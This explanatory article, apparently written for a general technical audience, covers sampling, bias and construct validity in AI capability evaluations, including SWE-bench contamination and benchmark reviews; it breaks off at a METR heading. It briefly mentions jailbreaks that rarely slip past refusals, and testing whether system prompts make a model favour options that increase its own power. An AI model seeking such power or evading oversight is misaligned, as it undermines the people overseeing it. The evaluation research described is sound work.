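# Sampling and Validity in AI Capability Evaluation

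## What an evaluation samples and what it is used to claim

In an AI capability evaluation, people give an AI model a set of tasks, score its outputs, and draw a conclusion about what the model can do or how it will behave. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, simulated cyberattacks or requests for dangerous information. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies and independent researchers run them too. In each case, the evaluators observe a small amount of behaviour and draw a conclusion about a much larger amount. Two older fields study this kind of inference. Statistics covers how a sample relates to the population behind it, and psychometrics, the science of mental testing, covers whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure.

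In a simple safety test, a developer writes 1,000 prompts that ask a chatbot how to make dangerous chemicals, and the chatbot answers each prompt once. A grader reads the answers and finds no usable instructions, so the developer releases the model to several million people. This example is invented, but its proportions are ordinary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. It describes the standard practice as flagging a risk if any output shows the unwanted behaviour, so this test would flag no risk.

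### Five things sampled at once

Each of the 1,000 prompts is an item, meaning a single task or question in the test. Together, the items stand in for every request of this kind that users will type, including requests in other languages and requests spread over several messages.

The test also samples outputs. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce hundreds of refusals and then a set of instructions. Each attempt at an item is a run, and this test had one run per item. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a single output to it shows a specified behaviour. Many of the queries they studied had elicitation probabilities above zero but under 1%. These included jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that had seemed not to work.

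An evaluation result also depends on the elicitation settings, which are the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that the tester uses to bring out what the model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing practice from an industry body of AI developers, says that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently on the same test from a model without them. An AI agent's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds results back to it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats its reliability figures as joint properties of the benchmark, the sampled tasks, the sampled scaffolds and the set of models in the ranking.

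The developer also tested one checkpoint, a saved version of the model, in one particular week. Training may continue after that, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that capabilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later, once people find better prompts or build better tools.

Finally, an evaluation samples contexts of use. The tester typed bare prompts, but customers will use the model inside products whose makers have given it a role and standing instructions (a system prompt). Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine, because any of these roles might affect its choices, for instance by making it favour options that increase its own power. Studies with human participants have the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises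 readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task, users and setting, not about AI in general.

So the figure of 1,000 counts only the items. The developer tested one run per item, with one set of settings, one checkpoint and one context, and writing 100,000 prompts would increase only the number of items.

### The vocabulary of sampling

Every claim based on a test has a target population, which is the full set of tasks, inputs, settings and dates that the claim is about. For the chemical test, it might be every request for such instructions that reaches the released model, in any product, until the developer withdraws the model. Evaluators can't draw at random from that population because most of it lies in the future. Instead, they draw from a sampling frame, which is the list or source that supplies the test items.

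Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used recorded ChatGPT conversations as their sampling frame. Their method, deployment simulation, has a new, unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. The frame excludes temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to improve models with their data. The researchers therefore say that their rates best describe this filtered traffic.

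Sampling frames built from public benchmarks can omit entire capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. None covered self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. An evaluator who samples from those questions will learn nothing about these capabilities, however large the sample.

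Two kinds of error separate a test result from the truth about the population:

measured value = population value + bias + sampling error

Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample's result and the population's value. A model that would answer 70% of all questions of some type correctly can easily score 67% or 73% on a random draw of 200 of them. Whether this error matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Chance in the selection of questions affects only estimates of generalized accuracy, which therefore have a wider margin of error. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized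 accuracy, so a leaderboard can support the claim that one model beat another on the test without showing that it is better at that kind of question.

Bias is a systematic difference between the measured value and the true value. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of real requests, but the testers write all their prompts in formal English, and it does so for only 0.5% of those. A thousand such prompts will give an estimate around 0.5%, and a million will give one very close to 0.5%, which is still only a quarter of the true rate. Larger samples reduce sampling error but not bias, and the extra precision can make the wrong number look more trustworthy.

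Reliability and validity come from psychometrics. A test is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if its results support the claims people base on them. Construct validity, the best-known type, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the capability it is said to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored expert and AI plans for nineteen rheumatology cases on two scales, in two runs. The scores were consistent between runs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 on one scale and 0.77 on the other, where 1 means perfect agreement. Yet the judge rated the experts above the AI for conformity with policy, and level with or below it for agreement with the evidence. The paper leaves open whether either scale tracks good care or later harm, and repeating the scoring would not settle that. Validity does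 require reliability, though, because a score that changes at random from one run to the next cannot be a valid measure of anything stable.

### Maximum, rate and harm

A developer could use the clean result on 1,000 prompts to support any of three statements, and each is about a different quantity.

| Claim | Quantity | Sample it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot give usable instructions" | A maximum: the best result across prompts, tools and attempts | A deliberate search with strong prompts, good tools and many runs |
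| "The model almost never gives them" | A rate: the share of outputs in ordinary use | A random draw from real or realistic traffic |
| "Release will lead to very little harm" | Expected harm: how often people meet the behaviour, and what follows | Data on users, their intentions and the obstacles they face, on top of test results |

The claim about a maximum concerns capability, or what a model can do when it is well equipped and trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers a philosophical definition: a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). Repeated success under fair conditions therefore establishes a capability, but failure may mean that the model lacks it, the prompt was poor, the tools were missing or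 the model refused.

A rate claim concerns propensity, which is how often a model does something under stated conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies that, together with capabilities, predict behaviour. For example, a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. A rate given without conditions, such as "the model deceives 2% of the time", has no definite meaning, because the figure depends on who is asking the model for what.

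Two chatbots can have the same rate of harmful answers but very different highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose each gives harmful instructions in 1 of every 10,000 answers to requests of a certain type. In chatbot A, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. In chatbot B, one prompt in 10,000 works every time and the others never work. The highest elicitation probability is therefore 0.0001 for A and 1 for B. A test that runs randomly drawn prompts once each cannot distinguish them. Either chatbot has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 prompts without a failure (0.9999 to the power 1,000). Rerunning a prompt that produced harmful instructions would quickly distinguish them, since B would comply every time and A almost never.

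Jones and colleagues have a measure for each side of this difference. Their worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Their behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold; with a threshold of one half it is zero for A and 1 in 10,000 for B. Their aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, with one output each, produces the behaviour:

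aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. After 100,000 requests the aggregate risk for chatbot A is above 99.99%, although no prompt works more than once in 10,000 tries. The experiments of Jones and colleagues showed the same pattern, with high aggregate risk where no individual query had a high elicitation probability. The worst-query risk also tends to grow as more people send more queries, while a rate stays put if the mix of queries does.

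Deliberately hard prompts are the right sample for a claim about the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers imitate attackers with different resources and often use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions. But Jones and colleagues note that optimising prompts to produce a behaviour can give false positives, instances too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss the behaviour altogether if the search covers the wrong kind of attack. A claim about a maximum therefore needs a stated limit on effort, such as what a lone amateur or a well-funded group could manage.

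OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set taken from real conversations in which its models had misbehaved, gives a badly distorted estimate of how often a model answers unsafely in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the hate-speech prompts in this set. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic the rate was 38 per 100,000 replies, about 400 times lower. Nobody at OpenAI reads the 15.9% as a forecast of everyday behaviour, but the two rates can also move in opposite directions. For help with violent wrongdoing, the unsafe share on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, so no fixed conversion factor could turn the first rate into the second.

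A sample of ordinary traffic gives a representative rate for common behaviours but little information about rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could measure behaviours only down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing such a failure. OpenAI therefore uses adversarial testing for severe but rare failures and simulated traffic for the rest.

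Claims about harm need two more terms, hazard and exposure. A hazard is a capability or behaviour that could cause harm, and exposure is how often, and in what circumstances, people or systems encounter it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that capability tests identify certain hazards, and that propensity tests are necessary for judging how likely the capabilities are to cause harm. Propensity tests are not sufficient, because that likelihood also depends on other factors. Frontier Model Forum lists the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals, and their chance of success under real conditions.

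To illustrate the chemical example with invented figures, suppose the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 100,000 of them asks for dangerous instructions, 1 in 1,000 of the answers is usable, and 1 in 500 of the people who receive a usable answer has the will and means to act on it. That gives 100 requests a day, 0.1 usable answers a day, and about one attempt every 14 years. The safety test provides evidence only about the 1 in 1,000. If traffic grows tenfold, so does the expected number of attempts, even if the model doesn't change. The calculation also underestimates the risk because it treats the factors as independent. People who intend harm will rephrase and retry until something works, so they will get a disproportionate share of the usable answers.

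### Who relies on the results

Developers use evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. Many have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as giving novices significant help in building biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluations establish whether a model has reached one of these capability thresholds, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

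Government bodies have begun to work on evaluation methods. NIST invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for testing language models, which says that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities. But claims about how often a model behaves in a certain way need real traffic, which is private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see it, so the company that sells a model often holds the best evidence about its everyday behaviour.

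If a test misses a hazard, the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needed, and the public bears the consequences. If a test raises a false alarm, the developer pays for more testing, adds restrictions that legitimate users will notice, or delays a useful product. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a capability is worse than running an extra test. This argument is sound for extra tests, which the Forum says take from a few days to a couple of weeks for most models near a threshold. It is weaker for withholding a model outright, where a false alarm may also have serious consequences. Much also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that can quickly modify or restrict a deployed model has a second chance to catch harm that builds up gradually, but not harm that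 arrives suddenly and at full size.

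## Construct validity: does the score measure the capability it names?

A developer who compares a test score with a capability threshold assumes that the score measures the capability named in the threshold. If a software engineering test mostly rewards models for remembering published code, the comparison is invalid no matter how many items the test has. Psychologists use the term "construct" for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extroversion. The reasoning and coding ability of language models are also constructs.

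Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets them out for AI benchmarks. Suppose an insurer wants a model to assess claims for storm damage and is considering a benchmark of 300 multiple-choice questions about insurance policies. The benchmark has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like a test of assessing claims. It has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the work, including estimating repair costs and spotting fraud. It has ecological validity to the extent that it resembles the real setting, where claims arrive with blurred photographs, missing receipts and no list of answers to choose from. It has predictive validity if models with higher scores later make fewer mistakes on real claims.

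Convergent validity requires the scores to agree with scores on other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with scores on tests of different skills. If the benchmark ranked models in exactly the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, the insurer would have no reason to think the benchmark measured claims assessment in particular.

### From a score to a capability

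GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems written in words. The model reads a problem and gives a short answer, and a program marks the answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. To get from a high score on GSM8K to the claim that a model can reason mathematically, an evaluator needs five premises:

1. The benchmark's makers have defined mathematical reasoning clearly enough to say what counts as having it.
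2. The problems call on that ability.
3. Little else affects the score.
4. The program marks right answers right and wrong answers wrong.
5. The model worked out the answers and did not remember them.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example, and GSM8K does fairly well on the definition. Its makers describe it as a set of school problems that use basic arithmetic and are useful for probing informal reasoning. The third premise is shakier. The makers attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic, for which they gave their own model a calculator. A model without one could reason equally well and score lower. Bean and colleagues suggest having models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate. The fifth premise fails at least in part. Models did significantly worse on newly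 written questions of the same kind, probably because GSM8K questions had appeared in their training data.

A benchmark score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broader one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they doubt that its results can be extended to "logical reasoning".

Skills that a test isn't meant to measure can affect the result far more than they do in GSM8K. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article by Bean, Hafner and colleagues in Transformer, describes a model that is bad at producing JSON and therefore appears incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Testing the formatting skill separately would show how much of the failure it explains.

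### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how published benchmarks deal with these problems, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't test language models' capabilities, introduced no benchmark, or needed unsuitable inputs such as audio. In a trial on 50 papers that humans had already sorted, it reached an F1 score of 84%, a measure that accounts for both wrongly kept and wrongly rejected papers. Of the remaining 522 papers, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered a long questionnaire about each.

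Two reviewers independently assessed a random 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means the reviewers gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. The percentages below are therefore rough estimates, and differences of a few points between them mean little.

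Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. For 61.2% of benchmarks, the makers treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret unless they also test the parts.

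Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation. The makers chose at least some items by targeted sampling (mapping out the range of tasks and picking from it deliberately) in 55.2% of benchmarks, by criterion sampling (filtering a larger set by fixed rules) in 46.2%, and by random sampling in 17.1%. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easily available, supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%.

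The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) shows the risk of choosing a test for convenience. AI developers often use its problems, which are hard and have definite answers. But the exam is meant for students without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Easy arithmetic is a sensible way to isolate students' mathematical insight, but it makes the problems unrepresentative of the whole job for a company that wants a model to do engineering calculations.

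Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the others, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a small lead is due to chance. Slightly more than half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, but this includes papers that merely suggested their design better captured users' intentions. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar abilities appeared in 35.2%, with human performance in 32.4%, and with a more realistic setting in 31.2%.

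Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review. Companies may use those for their most important decisions, so the review is better evidence about academic practice than about release testing. The review also relies on what papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued for it, and it can lack validity even if they did, as happened with one of the most carefully checked coding tests.

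### SWE-bench: wrong marks and remembered answers

SWE-bench (2023) takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report faults as "issues" and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests". The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must repair the code. A program then runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, and tests that check whether anything else has broken. The model is not shown these tests, and its code must pass all of them.

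Many of the original items were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each item, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about its own runs of the test, 93 developers took part in the review. Epoch previously estimated that 5–10% of the remaining items were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

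Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each item, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

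The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited items, was that the tests required details the model could not have inferred. The tests for one item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of items, the tests checked functionality that the issue didn't describe. For one item from the algebra package sympy, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the issue describes only one. A further 5.1% of items had other faults.

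The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited items, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, so unfair tests are especially likely among them. The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of all 500, still well above Epoch's estimate. That share is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 items. Those could have the opposite fault, tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, and auditing items that a model fails is a poor way to find it.

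OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per item. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code for one item when given only the item's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

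These findings establish that the models had been exposed to answers, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. The recent rise of six percentage points equals 30 items, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, so exposure could plausibly account for it. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development, and stopped reporting its scores. That conclusion concerns the top of the scale, and OpenAI still holds that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

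Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, affects scores differently from a grading error. In a grading error, the test program gives a piece of code the wrong mark, wherever the code came from. Overly strict tests lower scores and lax ones raise them, and correcting the tests removes the error for every model. With contamination, the mark may be correct, but the model reproduced the code from memory. This raises scores by different amounts for models with different training data, and correcting the tests doesn't help.

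Unfair tests and memorized answers can also combine to reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 items, 80 have tests that nobody could pass without inside knowledge. Model A has never seen the answers. It solves 90% of the 420 fair items and none of the unfair ones, and scores 75.6%. Model B solves only 85% of the fair items but has memorized enough answers to pass 31 unfair ones, so it scores 77.6% and ranks higher despite being worse at programming.

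When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer, more realistic tasks where its tests had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice after a second audit. An automated filter examined all 731 public items and flagged 286. After AI agents investigated the flagged items, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to an item, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. However, the audits used different methods, and the first covered only part of its benchmark.

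The second audit also found lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all items and the agents in 4.1%. Models can pass broken items, so these items do not simply cap the score. The best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 items, but the engineers faulted all but 482. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 105 broken items. Lax tests, lucky guesses and memory could each have contributed.

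Epoch's own results show how easily something besides the model can change a score. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could process, and the same models scored significantly higher.

### What would make "reasoning" the right name?

Better tests and secret items can deal with grading errors and memorized answers, but they don't settle what "reasoning" means when applied to a language model, or what would show that a test measures it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares psychologists' three main accounts of construct validity.

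Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. For example, psychologists expect human reasoning ability to correlate with working memory and to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. On this view, a reasoning test is valid if its scores follow that pattern. Samuel Messick (1989), and later Michael Kane, argued that validation applies to the interpretation and use of a score. Someone who chooses a legal assistant based on a reasoning score would then have to defend each step from the score to that decision, including the ethical consequences. Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) set a stricter condition, that the attribute must exist in whoever takes the test and that differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

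Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's condition is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. A defender of the condition could point to interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside models that produce their behaviour. Freiesleben replies that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the location of a landmark. A defender could also accept that no valid measurement of model capabilities is possible yet. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since people need words for capabilities to describe and predict what models do.

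Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane say a great deal about using scores and little about what the scores measure. Kane did accept that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben therefore recommends that researchers start with the network. They would then write a benchmark for each narrow task that makes up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or completing a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted score. Finally, they would check whether that score correlates with other capabilities as the network predicts.

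Borsboom objected that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, while it is easy to run more tests on the same model. He also responds to the objection that correlations never prove a cause, arguing that a real causal structure would produce correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary condition.

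A mismatch between the data and the theory's predicted relations among capabilities is harder to handle. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, contrary to the pattern in humans. Either the tests are bad or the theory is wrong for these models, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. This is reasonable today, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark can never discover that the theory is wrong.

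The choice of network matters most here. Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities, partly because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, considers the wholesale transfer of such theories misguided and describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who sorted a leaderboard's tests into abilities from the theory but could not get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 models. This is one study with a limited set of tests, but it counts against treating the human network as more than a first guess.

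Freiesleben accepts that Messick and Kane will become more relevant once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. To some extent this has already happened. Kearns notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies certain models as posing systemic risk partly on the basis of benchmarks. A regulator who relies on a score needs an argument for that use, as well as a good theory of what reasoning is.

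### Estimating capabilities from many scores

Kearns looks for capabilities in the scores themselves, by a method that combines two older ones. The first is the factor model, which psychologists use to explain many test results by a few hidden abilities:

scores = loadings × abilities + error

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on an ability, and the error term accounts for the quirks of individual tests, such as a confusing instruction. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict performance from the size of a model or the computing power used to train it. A later variant by Ruan and colleagues (2024) compresses a model's benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and treats those as the model's capabilities. This variant has no error term, so a quirk of one benchmark can count as ability.

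In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with an allowance for error:

transformed scores = loadings × (weights × log of model size) + error

The transformation adjusts scores for guessing. If c is the score expected from pure guessing, the main part of the transformed score is log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]. On questions with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0. As ability rises in equal steps, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near the guessing level and near 100%.

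Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor model found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation the question sets shared and was correlated with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors concerned simple counting and parsing (41%), reasoning and a feel for meaning (36%), and keeping track of many steps (14%). The third ability appeared mostly in the largest models.

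According to Kearns, the single "general ability" found in earlier studies was a stand-in for model size. The thesis's results make this doubtful. A version of the analysis that used the S-shaped curve but left out model size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. Size may also be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for it. Older children are better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, so adjusting for age weakens the link between the two skills, but both skills are still real.

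Adding size improved the two statistical indices that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but the plain measures of fit became slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a question set left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for size alone. It did better than Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). Kearns adds a way to include size and measurement error in the same model, but there is still little evidence that this yields more accurate estimates of capability.

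### Can a flawed test still rank models?

Many benchmark users could accept all these faults and keep using benchmarks. They might argue that a bad item is usually bad for every model, so the better model still scores higher. They might add that rankings on different benchmarks tend to agree, so the faults of any one benchmark can't matter much. Kearns makes the related point that several imperfect mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate than one.

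Across the 19 question sets, the average rank correlation was 0.64 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that size predicts. This agreement is useful evidence for someone choosing a general-purpose model. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between benchmarks, so averaging five mathematics tests won't reveal that a model was trained on the answers to all of them.

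Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For the capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as well across concepts as within them. The correlations that make benchmarks look trustworthy as rankings therefore also make it doubtful that their labels name different abilities. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, produced closer agreement than a shared concept.

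High correlations are also weak evidence that a test can correctly order models with similar scores. The open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and nearly any test will place most of the very large models above most of the very small ones. The same test might not correctly order two leading models a point apart, since contamination alone could determine which one scores higher.

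Safety decisions often depend on a model's score, which can be wrong even when the ranking of models is right. If faulty tests lower every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that should score above a 70% threshold may fall below it. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework for safety, so tests that reject correct code could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

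Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since they may define the concept in different but legitimate ways, but it does mean that a good result on one can't substitute for a result on another. They also found individual benchmarks that seemed mislabeled. For example, BBQ is meant to measure social bias, or prejudice about groups of people, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Recent announcements of commercial models often report this score as their only measure of social bias, so an apparent drop in prejudice may be mostly better reasoning.

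## Representativeness: do the items stand for the tasks that matter?

A test can measure programming skill without covering the kinds of programming that matter. Even with perfect grading and no leaked answers, a high score on SWE-bench Verified would mainly be evidence that a model can repair large Python libraries, and much weaker evidence that it can build a phone app.

Representativeness is how closely the sampled items match the target population in the respects that affect the result. It depends on which population the claim is about, so the same 500 items can represent one population well and another badly. Differences that don't affect the result don't matter, so if a model repairs banking and hospital software equally well, a test can include them in any proportion. But if the model fails more often on longer jobs, a test with too many short ones will overstate its success rate.

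### Five ways to choose items

Suppose a software company wants to know how many of last year's 10,000 programming jobs a model could have done, but can test it on only 200. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing test items by random or stratified sampling, but benchmark makers often use other methods.

| Design | How the company chooses its 200 jobs | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | It takes jobs that already have automatic tests | A claim about those 200 jobs |
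| Criterion | It applies fixed rules, such as "in Python, under 100 lines changed" | A claim about jobs that meet the rules, if it tests all of them or a random draw |
| Targeted | It lists 20 kinds of job and picks ten examples of each | Evidence about every kind on the list, but no overall rate |
| Random | It gives all 10,000 jobs the same chance of selection | An overall rate, with a sampling error that it can calculate |
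| Stratified | It sorts the 10,000 jobs by kind and draws at random within each kind | A rate for each kind, and an overall rate after weighting |

Convenience sampling is risky because whatever makes an item easy to get may also make it easy to solve. Jobs with automatic tests, for example, probably had clearer requirements than the rest. A random sample avoids this problem but yields little data on rare jobs. If 1% of the jobs are security repairs, a random sample of 200 will include two on average, with a 13% chance of including none. With a stratified sample, the company can include 40 security repairs and then give them 1% of the weight in the overall score.

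Targeted sampling can also guarantee 40 security repairs, but a person picks them and may prefer tidy examples. The result then depends partly on that person's taste, and no formula can calculate how much. Even a random draw represents only its sampling frame. If customers ask for different work next year, a sample from last year's 10,000 jobs will no longer represent what they want.

### Reweighting a score

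When a benchmark has the right kinds of item in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can correct the score. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

If the customers' work is 30% easy and 70% hard, the same success rates imply a much lower figure:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

Reweighting can also change which model scores higher. A second model that solves 80% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones scores 74% on the benchmark, two points behind the first. On the customers' work it would score 59%, 18 points ahead of the first.

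Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows the true proportions and the benchmark's hard items are about as hard as the hard work in use. It also magnifies the effect of chance. Each of the 20 hard items is worth 1 point of the original score but 3.5 points of the reweighted one, so two lucky successes would raise the reweighted score from 41% to 48%.

Reweighting can't make up for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out, because the evaluator has no success rate on those tasks to weight. Suppose a tenth of the customers' requests are so vague that somebody must first find out what the customer wants, and the benchmark has no such items. If the success rate on the other nine-tenths is 41%, the overall rate could be anything from 36.9% to 46.9%. If the missing kind made up half of the work, the range would be 20.5% to 70.5%. Testing more items of the kinds already in the benchmark would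 not narrow either range.

### How METR turns human time into a score

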